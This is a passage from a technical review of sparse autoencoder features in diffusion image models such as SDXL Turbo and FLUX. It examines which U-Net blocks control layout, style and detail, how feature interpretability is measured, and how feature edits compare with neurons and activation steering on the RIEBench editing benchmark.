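The caption of their results table almost certainly gives the two numbers in each cell in the wrong order. It lists the change outside first, then the change inside, which would mean that every edit in every block changes the picture more where the feature is inactive. That would contradict the conclusion. It would also be very strange for the change to be three times larger where the feature's activation is zero, because the edit adds nothing there. The figures below use the reversed order, with each cell giving the change inside, the change outside and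 their ratio.

| Block | Strength −10 | Strength −5 | Strength 5 | Strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 148 / 116 (1.3) | 124 / 94 (1.3) | 101 / 79 (1.3) | 129 / 106 (1.2) |
| mid.0 | 69 / 32 (2.1) | 39 / 19 (2.1) | 33 / 15 (2.2) | 60 / 30 (2.0) |
| up.0.0 | 105 / 38 (2.7) | 78 / 24 (3.3) | 64 / 23 (2.7) | 89 / 37 (2.4) |
| up.0.1 | 125 / 27 (4.7) | 73 / 16 (4.5) | 69 / 22 (3.1) | 99 / 35 (2.8) |

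The best quantitative evidence for a division between the blocks comes from comparing how much an edit changes the region where the feature fires with how much it changes the rest of the picture. An edit in down.2.1 changes the rest nearly as much as the region, at every strength. In up.0.1, the change inside the region is 3.1 times the change outside at strength 5 and 4.5 times at strength −5. These ratios are more reliable than the raw sizes of the changes, because updates differ in scale from block to block and the same strength may be a large push in one block and a small one in another.

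The ratios for mid.0 are about 2, between those of down.2.1 and up.0.0. So its features act somewhat locally, even though the changes they cause are small.

### Why the editing benchmark rarely picks down.2.1

The counts from RIEBench, the researchers' editing benchmark, don't match this description of the blocks. The benchmark generates two images from the same noise, using prompts that differ in one respect, such as "bunny" and "pig". It then moves features from one generation into the other. To choose them, it ranks the features from all four blocks together by how much each feature's share of the total activation differs between the two images. Surkov and colleagues counted how often each block's features were chosen for nine kinds of edit.

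Features from up.0.1 ranked first for changes of colour, material, background and style. Features from up.0.0 ranked first for adding, deleting or changing an object and for changes of content or pose. Few of the selected features came from mid.0 or down.2.1. The researchers call this surprising for down.2.1, because its features had strong effects when they painted with them by hand.

The paired prompts could partly explain the down.2.1 result. Two images that start from the same noise and almost the same prompt often have the same framing, with the animal in the same place. A feature that is equally active in both gets a score of zero, however much it matters for the picture. The benchmark would then not select layout features, because there is no difference in layout to transfer. Surkov and colleagues make a similar argument about up.0.0, whose features they think work well in the benchmark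 because the paired prompts already supply the right context, but they don't apply it to down.2.1.

But shared layout can't be the whole explanation. The down.2.1 features in the sloth image mostly stood for objects, and an object feature should differ between a bunny and a pig. Pose edits are another problem. One pair consists of a cartoon dog lying down and the same dog jumping up, which is a change in the arrangement of the picture if anything is, yet up.0.0 still leads in that category. (It has only 20 examples, so its counts are the least reliable.)

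A better explanation may be that the benchmark counts features without weighing their effects. If down.2.1 has one feature for a whole sloth while up.0.0 has separate features for the jaw, the collar and the buttons, then changing the animal will involve more up.0.0 features, even if the single down.2.1 feature changes the image more. The ranking also depends only on activations, which may not reflect how much a feature changes the image. Surkov and colleagues take the low counts for mid.0 as a sign of low causal impact and call up.0.0 the most effective block for editing objects, but the counts don't directly support either claim. A fairer test would be to transfer the features of one block at a time and compare the resulting images.

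### How far the division holds in other models and methods

Tinaz and colleagues looked for a similar division in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They labelled each feature with the objects on which it fires, then used the features to predict where each object named in the prompt would appear in the final image. They scored each prediction by its overlap with a segmentation model's outline of the object in that image. The method worked in all three blocks they studied, and they report no strong specialisation for composition. Predictions from the up-path block were the most accurate and those from the bottleneck the least, which they attribute to the bottleneck's coarser 8 × 8 grid. In all three blocks they also found features that fire fairly evenly over the whole image, possibly for style or setting.

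These results don't directly contradict each other, because Tinaz and colleagues tested whether a block's features contain the layout, while the ablations in SDXL Turbo tested what happens to the layout when the block's update is removed. A block that adds whiskers in the right place must have some information about where the cat's face is, so its features will reflect the layout even if an earlier block determined it. The up.0.0 features of SDXL Turbo, such as those for jaws and collars, would probably do well in the same test. Tinaz and colleagues also took their up-path block from right next to the bottleneck, so they may have missed whichever block has the role that up.0.1 has in SDXL Turbo.

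Findings about the bottleneck conflict more. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, Tinaz and colleagues could move objects around the picture by steering bottleneck features during early denoising steps, although they needed a very large strength. In SDXL Turbo, edits to the bottleneck block, mid.0, have barely visible effects. The bottleneck's role evidently differs between the two U-Nets, which is not that surprising given how differently they distribute their transformer layers.

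Work on SDXL itself, without sparse autoencoders, mostly agrees about two of the blocks. *InstantStyle* (2024), a style-transfer method, located style in up.0.1 and spatial layout in down.2.1, according to *One-Shot Learning for Pose-Guided Person Image Synthesis in the Wild* (2024), a paper on generating pictures of people in a given pose. That paper's own tests showed that up.0.0 also contributes to style.

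*Abstract-LoRA* (2026) tested blocks differently, by feeding a second prompt to one SDXL block while all the others received the original. Changing the prompt in one block replaced the subject but kept the background, and changing it in another block did the reverse. So subject and background can also be separated by block, a division that isn't among the four roles.

*One-shot Embroidery Customization via Contrastive LoRA Modulation* (2025) reports that no single SDXL block captures the look of embroidery, which is largely independent of colour, because the block usually used for style mixes the two. No single content block could reproduce a detailed design either. "Style" in up.0.1 seems to mean colour, light and surface pattern, so a style that also depends on shapes or on how things are drawn will involve other blocks.

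### One dictionary for all four blocks

Training a separate dictionary for each block makes it hard to tell whether two blocks use the same feature. In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) trained a single dictionary of 10,240 features on the same four blocks of SDXL, over all 50 denoising steps. They don't report how many features are active in several blocks and how many in only one, so the most direct measure of specialisation is still missing.

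They do report which features respond to particular concepts, and how strongly. At mid.0, feature 6223 ranks among the top ten for cats, dogs and horses, and its average activation is 10 to 100 times lower for the other concepts they tested. It activates on the animal's body whatever the species or pose. Its meaning is much clearer than that of most mid.0 features in the sloth image, but it is shared between concepts, not between blocks.

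Lei and Yao also compared how much each block contributes to the activation of a concept's features. For most concepts, down.2.1 contributes the most. Its share generally falls as denoising proceeds, while the shares of mid.0 and up.0.1 rise. Their results for trains, benches, horses and airplanes show strong down.2.1 features that weaken over the steps and up.0.1 features that strengthen.

The large share for down.2.1 bears on the puzzle in the editing benchmark. Lei and Yao also selected features by comparing prompts that differ in only one concept, so paired prompts alone don't hide the role of down.2.1. Unlike Surkov and colleagues, they chose ten features from each block instead of ranking the features of all blocks together, and they added up activations instead of counting features. This makes the counting explanation more plausible, though not certain, because the model and the dictionary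 are different and Lei and Yao first rescaled each block's updates by their average size, which affects how the shares compare. Xiahou and colleagues also found strong down.2.1 activations for nudity in SDXL Turbo, but they show only one image as an example.

Even a full list of shared features from this dictionary would need careful interpretation, because Lei and Yao's training method encourages the blocks to use the same features. It penalises the difference between each block's average feature activations and those of mid.0. A feature that fires in all four blocks could therefore be a product of this penalty. A feature that fires in only one block despite the penalty would be better evidence that the block has a role of its own.

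## How interpretable the features are

The sloth case study found features with obvious meanings, but nine features from one prompt can't show how typical they are of a dictionary. Measuring interpretability across thousands of features means assessing their specificity, their sensitivity and the accuracy of their labels separately. A feature is specific if the images it fires on have something in common, and sensitive if it fires whenever that thing is present. A feature that fires only on red sneakers but misses half of them is specific but not sensitive, and the label "footwear" would be too broad for it.

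### What a feature's images have in common

Surkov and colleagues measured the specificity of features in SDXL Turbo without labels. For each feature, they ranked the images on which it fires by its average activation over the grid, drew ten at random from the top 5 per cent, and averaged the CLIP similarity over all pairs. They did the same for the neurons of each block. Random images average 0.57, and images generated from the same prompt average 0.89, which serves as a practical ceiling.

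| Block | Features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| mid.0 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| up.0.0 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| up.0.1 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

On a scale where random images are at 0 per cent and images from the same prompt are at 100 per cent, the features reach 41 to 59 per cent and the neurons 25 to 31 per cent. For down.2.1, the researchers also tested principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. A set of 50 components scored 0.66, about the same as neurons, and the full set scored 0.58, barely better than chance.

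Scores vary widely within each block, typically by about 0.10 around the mean for features and 0.07 to 0.09 for neurons. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen down.2.1 feature scores higher than a randomly chosen neuron about four times in five, but a mid.0 feature does so only about three times in five. The advantage at mid.0 is small, but the sample is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

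This test compares whole images, so it can overrate or underrate how interpretable a feature is. Feature 4955 of up.0.1, the animal-print feature, has a clear meaning, but its images will have rather low CLIP similarity because their subjects differ. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) describes a harder case, a diffusion model feature that responds to compositions running from the top left to the bottom right. The images that activate it share no object or texture, and looking through them doesn't clearly reveal the pattern. The pattern became clear only in synthetic visualisations of the feature, which showed strokes along the same diagonal.

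The specificity score can also make a feature seem more interpretable than it is. For example, a feature that fires on cupboard handles would get a high score because the kitchens in its images look alike. A high score therefore shows that a feature's images are alike, but not that the feature represents what makes them alike.

### Captions for the down.2.1 features

To get labels to test, Surkov and colleagues had GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, write one for each down.2.1 feature. It received five images on which the feature was inactive, nine with rising activation, and the five with the highest activation. Another passage in the paper gives four rising images instead of nine. GPT-4o also received copies of the active images with the inactive regions faded out or hidden. They instructed it to reason first and then write a phrase of at most 15 words.

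Some of the resulting captions are specific, such as "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses" for feature 9. Others seem vaguer than the images warrant. Feature 5115 has the caption "Handling or manipulating various objects", but two of its example images come from prompts about a woman holding up a photo and a man holding up a tennis ball, so "Someone holding something up" would have been closer.

The researchers scored each caption by its CLIP similarity to images from the feature's top 5 per cent. The average was 0.21, compared with 0.12 for random images. Images generated from the caption scored 0.25, which gives an upper bound, so the average is about 70 per cent of the way from the random score to the bound. These figures aren't comparable with the specificity scores, because CLIP similarities between text and images run lower than those between two images.

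A caption can do well on this test and still be too broad, since "clothing" accurately describes images full of plaid shirts. Better evidence for the labels comes from images that GPT-4o never saw. When the researchers switched a feature on with an empty prompt, the resulting images had an average similarity of 0.19 to the feature's caption, close to the 0.21 for images that activate the feature naturally. So on average the caption describes both what activates the feature and what the feature produces.

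The example captions match the images from the $k = 10$ dictionary, so the caption scores are evidence about those features only.

For the other three blocks, Surkov and colleagues found the captions unsatisfactory and left them out. They attribute this to the features' subtler effects on the image. That explanation doesn't quite fit the procedure, because GPT-4o saw only images that activate a feature, not the results of edits. A likelier cause seems to be that many features in up.0.0 and mid.0 fire on a part of an object or on one side of it. A model that must sum up a dozen pictures in one phrase will tend to name the object and miss the part or the position.

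### Whether a feature fires when it should

The sensitivity test also depends on the captions, so it covers only down.2.1. For each feature, Surkov and colleagues used a sentence-embedding model to find the 100 prompts closest in meaning to the caption among 1.5 million LAION-COCO prompts. They generated images from these prompts and counted how many activated the feature over more than a given share of their area.

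| Share of the image that must be active | Feature's own prompts | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| more than 0% | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| more than 10% | 0.40 | 0.003 |
| more than 30% | 0.27 | 0.001 |

The average feature fires somewhere in 60 per cent of the images that should contain its concept, ten times the baseline rate. Results at the stricter thresholds partly reflect how large the object is. A 30 per cent threshold requires a feature to fire in 77 of the grid's 256 cells, and eyewear rarely covers that much of an image.

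The misses are harder to interpret. The standard deviation across features is 0.32, which is very large for a score between 0 and 1, so some features must be nearly always on for their prompts and others nearly always off. Surkov and colleagues suggest that some captions are imprecise and that SDXL Turbo doesn't always generate what the prompt describes. Features may also compete, because only ten can fire at each position. If the dictionary has several features for shoes, each may fire on only some of the shoes. To tell these causes apart, one would have to check the images for the concept first, then see which features fired on it.

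### Matching features to masks instead of captions

Tinaz and colleagues avoid using language models to label features. They argue that a language model's weaknesses end up in the labels, including poor spatial reasoning, miscounting, trouble with structure and appearance, and a tendency to describe objects that aren't there. Labels also change with the wording of the instructions. Labelling with a language model is too expensive to do on many images, so each label rests on a small sample, at most a few dozen images per feature in the SDXL Turbo work.

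Their alternative is a concept dictionary, which is a lookup table from each feature to a list of object names. (It shouldn't be confused with the autoencoder's dictionary of feature vectors.) They generated images from 40,000 prompts that they had not used in training and recorded where each feature fired. One vision model then tagged the objects in each image, another located them, and a third drew their outlines, so that every object had a name and a mask. The researchers rescaled each feature's activation map to run from 0 to 1 and counted every cell above 0.1 as active. They then computed the overlap between the active area $A$ and an object's mask $M$:

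$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap M|}{|A \cup M|}$$

If the overlap is greater than 0.5, the object's name goes on the feature's list. Suppose a dog covers 60 cells and a feature is active on 50, of which 40 lie on the dog. The dog and the feature together cover 70 cells, so the overlap is 40/70, or 0.57, and the feature gets the label "dog". A feature that fires only on the dog's face, say on 15 cells, has an overlap of 15/60, or 0.25. It gets no label from the dog, however reliably it finds dog faces, unless the vision models also outlined the face.

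*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes an earlier method, Network Dissection, in which Bau and colleagues scored each unit of an image classifier against pixel masks for a set of concepts that people had labelled. Tinaz and colleagues replace the human masks with automatic ones, which lets the list of concepts grow with the images but also introduces the errors of three vision models. They note that their features sometimes outline an object better than the reference mask does.

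Masks work well for features that represent whole objects, but poorly for others. An object's outline is little help in interpreting a feature that fires evenly over the whole picture. To find a feature for a cartoon look, Tinaz and colleagues had to inspect the top images by eye as well as consult the table. They also found several features that fire on the same region, such as the food in a bowl, and suggest that one might represent "food" and another "round". The table would list both under the same food.

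To measure how coherent and distinct the lists are, the researchers turned each object name into a word embedding. They then computed how close the names on a list lie to their average (cohesion) and how similar the averages of different features are (separability, where lower is better). Cohesion rises from 0.588 at the first denoising step to 0.639 in the middle and 0.664 at the last, while separability falls from 0.433 to 0.363 and then 0.344. The researchers conclude that the concepts become purer and more distinct.

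The paper defines cohesion as an average distance, but a rise would then mean less cohesion, so the figures are presumably similarities. If the lists are shorter at late steps, both scores would improve even without any change in purity. A list with one name has perfect cohesion, while the averages of long lists drift towards the middle of the embedding space and so resemble each other.

### An explainer and a scorer for FLUX

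Shabalin and colleagues used a third method for FLUX.1 schnell, borrowed from research on language models. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had one model read the passages on which a neuron fires and write an explanation, then tested the explanation by using it to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each word. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later simplified the test to predicting only whether a feature fires on a passage. This change and the use of open models cut the cost by a factor of about 150, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026).

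In the version for images, an explainer looks at pictures on which blue paint marks where the feature is active. It describes the highlighted parts of each picture and then states what they have in common. A scorer sees one image at a time, together with the explanation, and returns a number between 0 and 1. Its instructions are to be very critical and to mark down vague descriptions. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash is both the explainer and the scorer.

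The scorer also sees the blue paint, so it judges whether a description fits a highlighted region, which is easier than predicting from the description alone whether a feature will fire. Shabalin and colleagues used the images that activate a feature most and mention no inactive images as a control. A description such as "bright areas" could therefore pass even if the feature doesn't fire on most bright areas. The scores give some evidence about specificity and the label, but almost none about sensitivity.

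They compared three kinds of unit at layer 18 of the double-stream blocks: features from a sparse autoencoder with 64,000 features and $k = 64$, MLP neurons, and features from Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA), a method that Leask and colleagues proposed for language models in 2025.

ITDA builds its dictionary from real activation vectors, so every feature can be traced back to the patch it came from. It tries to rebuild each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few vectors already in the dictionary, and adds the new vector if the error is above a threshold. A later step prunes the dictionary. The process takes minutes because there is no encoder to train. In the toy example from the first section, ITDA could add the vector (9, 18, 11, 4) whole, as one feature for shadowed red fur, whereas a sparse autoencoder would ideally split it into fur, red and shadow.

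At similar dictionary sizes, ITDA generally reconstructed the activations better than the sparse autoencoder. The two had comparable interpretability scores, and both beat the neurons. Shabalin and colleagues show the scores only as histograms, so it is hard to say how far ahead of the neurons they were. A few neurons, which fire on connected areas with a fixed meaning, scored extremely well.

Although the two methods scored equally, the researchers found a difference when they looked at the features themselves. ITDA features typically stood for colours, textures or regions of the picture and fired on scattered spots. The autoencoder's features more often stood for things such as hats and faces, and covered more of each object. A scorer that checks only whether a description fits will rate "blue areas" as highly as "hats", but the difference matters a great deal to someone who wants to edit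 an image. The researchers judged this by eye and illustrated it with five features of each kind, so it is unclear how general the difference is.

### Starting from the concept

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, start with a concept and look for its features, whereas the methods so far start with a feature and look for its meaning. They argue that the usual approach works for language because words provide natural labels for features, but breaks down for images because visual attributes occur together. A smile changes the mouth, cheeks and eyes at once, so it's unclear which feature should be labelled "smiling".

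They trained a sparse autoencoder on the bottleneck activations of diffusion models that generate only one kind of picture, such as faces, dogs or churches. In the main experiments on faces it had 65,536 features. They then froze it and, for each concept, trained a linear map from the feature activations $z$ to a change in the bottleneck activations:

$$\Delta h = W_\Delta z + b_\Delta$$

Training used 1,000 real images per concept and a loss that compares the edited image with a text description of the target, using CLIP. The features with the largest weights in $W_\Delta$ count as the concept's features. To check them, the researchers edit an image through the top feature alone and measure the result with what they call the Editing Precision Ratio (EPR):

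$$\text{EPR} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{non-target}} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{target}}$ is the average change in a classifier's score for the attribute, $\Delta_{\text{non-target}}$ is the average change for the other attributes, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An EPR of 1 means the target changed no more than the other attributes on average.

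In a separate test, He and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recognise each concept from its top features alone, a task in which guessing would be right half the time.

| Concept | EPR of CASL | EPR of the best rival | Accuracy, 1 feature | Accuracy, 16 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 4.47 | 3.36 | 67.1% | 99.3% |
| Big nose | 1.06 | 1.04 | 67.5% | 81.8% |
| Young | 1.82 | 1.69 | 65.5% | 85.5% |
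| Beard | 2.16 | 2.06 | 75.7% | 92.9% |
| Blond hair | 1.39 | 1.30 | 67.7% | 93.8% |

CASL has the highest EPR for every concept, but its lead is substantial only for smiling. For the other four concepts, its lead is between 0.03 and 0.13. These results come from 32 images per concept, and the spread around CASL's averages is 0.6 to 1.2. An EPR of 1.06 for "big nose" means the edit changes the nose barely more than anything else.

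The paper's text gives accuracy above 93 per cent for all the classifiers with 16 features, but its table shows 81.8 per cent for big noses and 85.5 per cent for youth. The single-feature results are more informative. One feature identified smiling faces with only 67.1 per cent accuracy, and a feature that really represented smiling should do much better. Recognising a concept takes many features, yet the edits were most precise with one, and EPR fell as the researchers added more.

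The design of the edit may explain some of this. CASL adds a column of $W_\Delta$, trained to produce the concept, to the activations instead of the feature's own decoder vector. In principle, training could attach a smile direction to any feature that is active on most faces. A successful edit then shows that $W_\Delta$ has learned how to make a face smile, and the classifier test is the better guide to whether the feature itself means "smiling". In that test, He and colleagues compare the accuracies only with chance, so one can't tell how well 16 neurons or 16 arbitrary features would have done.

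### How far to trust the judges

Nearly all of these scores come from another neural network, often CLIP. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, warn that scores built on a pretrained embedding model depend on that model's geometry. If the embeddings crowd into a few directions, even unrelated images get high similarity scores. This is probably part of why random images in the SDXL Turbo test score 0.57 rather than near zero. They propose a score computed from the on/off pattern of the features, without an outside encoder. It was less sensitive to this crowding, but they tested it on image-recognition models, not generators.

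A judge can also correctly identify a pattern that is trivial. Shabalin and colleagues acknowledge that their pipeline might pick up on simple characteristics such as colour, and leave the question to future work. They base this concern on *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), in which Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, these autoencoders had interpretability scores and reconstruction errors similar to those of autoencoders trained on trained models. A high average score therefore doesn't guarantee that the features reflect anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues recommend random networks as a routine baseline.

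The equivalent control for an image generator would take activations from a copy with random weights and keep the images from the trained model. This control might score well, because the text encoder is a separate network and would still supply meaningful prompt vectors. A feature in the random copy could fire whenever the prompt mentions sneakers, and it would look specific because the trained model's images for those prompts all show sneakers. At the first denoising step, though, the feature could hardly fire on the part of the picture where the sneakers will appear, because the input is pure noise and the trained weights determine the layout. A test that compares activation maps with object masks is therefore harder to pass by accident than one that compares whole images. At later steps, however, the input already contains a partly formed picture, and a random network could follow its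 colours and edges.

Surkov and colleagues compared the features with neurons and principal components, but both baselines come from the trained network. The specificity scores show that features are easier to interpret than neurons. It is still unknown how much of this interpretability the denoising network learned and how much the text encoder supplied.

Even a sound interpretability score may be a weak predictor of how useful a feature is. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models and compared their interpretability scores with how well their features steered the model's output. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was about 0.30, so the more interpretable of two randomly chosen autoencoders also steered better about 65 per cent of the time. When Wang and colleagues kept only the features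 that changed the model's predictions most, the correlation fell to about zero. Features in the mid.0 block of SDXL Turbo similarly have readable heatmaps but produce weak edits.

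## Editing images by switching features on and off

A direct way to test whether a feature is useful is to change it and look at the image. Surkov and colleagues did this with single features in SDXL Turbo, then built a benchmark, RIEBench, to compare feature edits with simpler ways of changing the same activations. Changing features worked better for most kinds of edit, but a method that needs no autoencoder also did well, so it is less clear how much the autoencoder contributes.

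### Three kinds of edit

Each edit uses a feature vector $f$ of length 1 to change a block's update $\Delta D_{ij}$ at position $(i, j)$ of the grid. The table gives the update after each edit.

| Edit | New update | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Painting | $\Delta D_{ij} + \alpha M_{ij} f$ | adding content in a chosen place |
| Scaling | $\Delta D_{ij} + \beta s_{ij} f$ | testing a feature where it already fires |
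| Empty prompt | $\gamma k \mu f$ | seeing what a feature produces alone |

In painting, the user draws a mask $M$, which is 1 inside the chosen area and 0 elsewhere. The edit adds the feature vector inside the mask at strength $\alpha$, whether or not the feature was already active there. For example, it can add ears to a pirate. The researchers built an app for this called SAEPaint. The mask matters most in up.0.1, whose features act locally. The researchers judged that switching these features on across the whole image for unrelated prompts, such as one about a classroom of excited students, did not suit this block. Painting the same features onto small areas worked much better.

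Scaling uses the feature's own activation $s_{ij}$ as the mask. Where the feature is inactive, $s_{ij}$ is zero and scaling changes nothing, so it can strengthen, weaken or reverse something in the image but can't introduce anything new. This makes scaling the better test of what a feature does in images where it is active.

The empty-prompt edit used in the sloth case study replaces the block's update with one feature at a multiple of its average activation $\mu$. It also gives a causal score for the down.2.1 block. The edited images score 0.19 for how well they match the feature's caption, compared with 0.21 for images that activate the feature naturally and 0.12 for random images. Switching on a single feature therefore recovers nearly four fifths of the gain over random images.

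This is good evidence that the features cause what their captions describe, but the test is easy. No prompt conflicts with the edit, no other feature in the block interferes, and the edit sets the feature to ten times its usual activation everywhere. In an ordinary edit, the feature has to take effect despite the influence of the rest of the picture.

### Why the edit goes on top of the original update

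The alternative is to encode the update into feature activations $s$, change some of them to get $\tilde s$, and decode the result, which brings in the reconstruction error discussed earlier. If $e$ is that error, the decoder returns

$$\Delta D_{ij} - e + \sum_\rho (\tilde s_\rho - s_\rho) f_\rho$$

where the sum runs over all features $\rho$. The sum is the edit that the researcher wants, and adding it directly to $\Delta D_{ij}$ leaves out the $-e$.

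In the toy example from the first section, the update was (9, 18, 11, 4), and the autoencoder with $k = 2$ returned (9, 18, 8, 0), losing the shadow. Suppose we want to remove red, which contributes (0, 6, 8, 0). Setting red to zero in the code and decoding gives (9, 12, 0, 0), so the shadow is lost along with the red. Subtracting the red part from the original update gives (9, 12, 3, 4), which keeps both the fur and the shadow.

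*ESSI* (Baker, 2026), a method for finding the features that belong to a named concept, edits several features of SDXL Turbo at once in the same way. The code changes the activations, decodes only the difference between the old and new ones, and applies the result to the block's original output.

Direct addition also has a weakness, because it preserves everything the chosen features don't account for, including any traces of the concept. Baker therefore trained a classifier on the raw activations to decide how strongly to suppress a concept, since this classifier can still detect the concept after the selected features are removed.

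### Guidance and the tiger texture

SDXL Turbo runs once per denoising step, so the formulas above are enough. The original SDXL uses classifier-free guidance, which runs the model both with and without the prompt at each step. The features that Surkov and colleagues trained on SDXL Turbo also work on SDXL if the edit treats the two passes differently.

Feature 4977 of up.0.1, for example, stands for tiger texture. Adding it to both the prompted and unprompted passes produced no tiger texture, even at twice the strength used in the other versions. Adding it to the prompted pass alone worked, and adding it there while subtracting it from the unprompted pass worked best.

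The guidance formula from the first section explains most of this. It is the same as $\tilde\epsilon = w\,\epsilon_{\text{prompted}} + (1 - w)\,\epsilon_{\text{unprompted}}$. Suppose that adding the feature to a pass shifts that pass's noise prediction by $\delta$. At $w = 8$ the guided prediction then shifts as follows:

- both passes: $8\delta - 7\delta = \delta$
- prompted pass only: $8\delta$
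- added to the prompted pass, subtracted from the unprompted pass: $8\delta + 7\delta = 15\delta$

Doubling the strength in both passes gives only $2\delta$, a quarter of what editing the prompted pass alone gives. Surkov and colleagues say that the effects inhibit each other, and this arithmetic is consistent with that, although a real network doesn't respond in exact proportion to an edit.

The recommended version's shift is almost twice that of the prompted-only edit at the same strength, so we can't tell from the images whether subtracting the feature has any benefit beyond making the edit stronger. Comparing it with a prompted-only edit at double strength would settle this.

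### How RIEBench works

RIEBench (Representation-based Image Editing Benchmark) measures how well editing the activations can give one image a property of another. It takes its prompts from PIEBench, a benchmark for editing images with text. Each example pairs an original prompt, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes", with an edit prompt, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes". The goal is to make the bunny image more like the pig image by moving features between them.

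1. SDXL Turbo generates both images in four steps from the same random noise, while the researchers record the activations in the four blocks.
2. Grounded SAM2, a vision model that outlines objects named in text, outlines the bunny in one image and the pig in the other.
3. The researchers average each feature's activation inside each outline, over all positions and denoising steps, and rank the features of all four blocks by how much more they belong to the pig.
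4. SDXL Turbo generates a third image from the bunny prompt and the same noise. During this run, the researchers add the top-ranked features where they were active in the pig image and subtract the bottom-ranked ones inside the outline of the bunny.

The ranking score for feature $\rho$ is the difference between its shares of the total activation in the two images:

$$\text{score}_\rho = \frac{s_\rho^{\text{pig}}}{\sum_{\rho'} s_{\rho'}^{\text{pig}}} - \frac{s_\rho^{\text{bunny}}}{\sum_{\rho'} s_{\rho'}^{\text{bunny}}}$$

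Some invented numbers make the ranking concrete. Suppose that only five features are active, with these average activations:

| Feature | Pig | Bunny | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| snout | 6 | 0 | 0.30 |
| pink skin | 4 | 0 | 0.20 |
| big eyes | 10 | 10 | 0.10 |
| white fur | 0 | 7 | −0.28 |
| long ears | 0 | 8 | −0.32 |

Moving two features in each direction would add a snout and pink skin and remove the fur and ears. The eyes would correctly stay the same, since both prompts include them. But the eye feature still gets a positive score, because it makes up half of the pig's total and only two fifths of the bunny's. Moving three features would therefore increase the eye feature unnecessarily.

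In the researchers' example, the edited image visibly blends traits of both animals. They can vary the blend by changing how many features they move and the strength of each.

The procedure varies slightly with the type of edit. To add an object, such as flowers in a woman's hair, the researchers compare the region where the flowers appear with the same region of the other image. To delete an object, they compare it with its background in the original image, then subtract the object's features and add those of the background. For colour, material and background edits, the two outlines don't match, so they spread the average activation evenly over the target region. The captions of the examples describe these edits this way, but the written list of procedures says that they keep the original positions. Style edits apply to the whole grid.

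The nine edit types are changing, adding or deleting an object, and changing content, pose, colour, material, background or style. For each type, the researchers generated both images for the first 50 examples. They kept an example only if both images showed the relevant thing and the outlines selected only that thing. This left 296 examples, from 20 for pose to 47 for style. The filter removes cases in which SDXL Turbo ignored the prompt or the outlining failed, so the results describe edits under favourable conditions.

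Each edited image is a point on a plot. The horizontal axis is its LPIPS distance from the original, which measures how much the edit changed the image. The vertical axis is its CLIP similarity to the edit prompt, which measures how well the image matches the requested edit. A good method reaches a high CLIP similarity at a low LPIPS distance. Varying a method's strength setting produces a series of points, and the useful comparison is between methods at the same LPIPS distance.

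### Features against neurons and plain steering

Surkov and colleagues compared three methods. One used features from their autoencoders, which had $k = 160$ and 5,120 features per block. Another used neurons from the MLP layers of the same blocks, 51,200 per block. They ranked the neurons in nearly the same way as the features, but rescaled them first because neuron ranges differ from layer to layer.

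The third method, activation steering, uses entire updates instead of individual units. It adds the pig's update inside the pig's outline and subtracts the bunny's update inside the bunny's outline, with the same strength for both. Researchers had used a similar method to steer language models.

For eight of the nine edit types, the features reached a higher CLIP similarity than the neurons or activation steering at the same LPIPS distance. The exception was deleting objects, which often moved instead of disappearing. In one example, the edit was meant to remove a laptop from a picture of a lion in a suit sitting at a table, but the laptop moved to another place.

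A likely reason is that the third image still uses the original prompt, which mentions the laptop. The edit suppresses the laptop's features inside its old outline, but cross-attention still passes the word "laptop" to every position in the picture, so the model can draw one somewhere else. The other edits have less of this problem because they replace what they remove. If this is right, applying the edit at every position should make deletion work better, though it could damage other parts of the picture.

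The comparison with neurons gives features an advantage, because a feature can represent anything the ten transformer layers of a block write, whether it comes from self-attention, cross-attention or the MLPs, while neurons belong only to the MLPs. Editing neurons therefore can't transfer what the attention layers contribute, including information from the prompt. Part of the features' lead may come from covering more of the block rather than from being better units. However, the researchers note that the neurons cover a good range of both scores.

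In the style example, which turns a photograph of a clown into pixel art, Surkov and colleagues concluded that they should have moved fewer features, and probably at a lower strength.

### What the features add

Activation steering did surprisingly well, and Surkov and colleagues call it highly effective. As they moved more features at strength 1, the feature edit approached the steering edit. At positions inside both outlines, this follows from the definition of the autoencoder. If someone moves every feature, the edit adds

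$$\sum_\rho (s_\rho^{\text{pig}} - s_\rho^{\text{bunny}}) f_\rho$$

which is the reconstructed pig update minus the reconstructed bunny update. Activation steering adds the same difference without the reconstruction error. A feature edit is thus a steering edit in pieces, and what the autoencoder offers is the option of leaving some of the pieces out.

Two images whose prompts differ in one word also differ in details nobody asked to change, such as the lighting or the tilt of the head. Plain steering applies all these differences together, and lowering its strength weakens the wanted and unwanted changes equally. Changing only the 20 features that differ most can leave out the small differences, which fits the finding that editing with features achieves more for a given amount of change.

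It is harder to say how much of this depends on the features themselves. The feature method has two settings, the number of features and their strength, while steering has only one, so the feature method has more chances to land on a good combination. RIEBench also has no control that splits the steering vector another way, such as into principal components, which Surkov and colleagues tried only in their interpretability test. If steering with only the largest few principal components worked equally well, the benefit would come from partial steering in general.

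The benchmark also makes no use of what the features mean, since the ranking picks them automatically from a pair of images. A feature that nobody could label would work as well as one for snouts. The method also needs the pig image to make the bunny more pig-like, so it adds nothing for a user who only wants a picture of a pig. The results are evidence that the features are causal and fairly specific, but they are a poor guide to the features' practical value.

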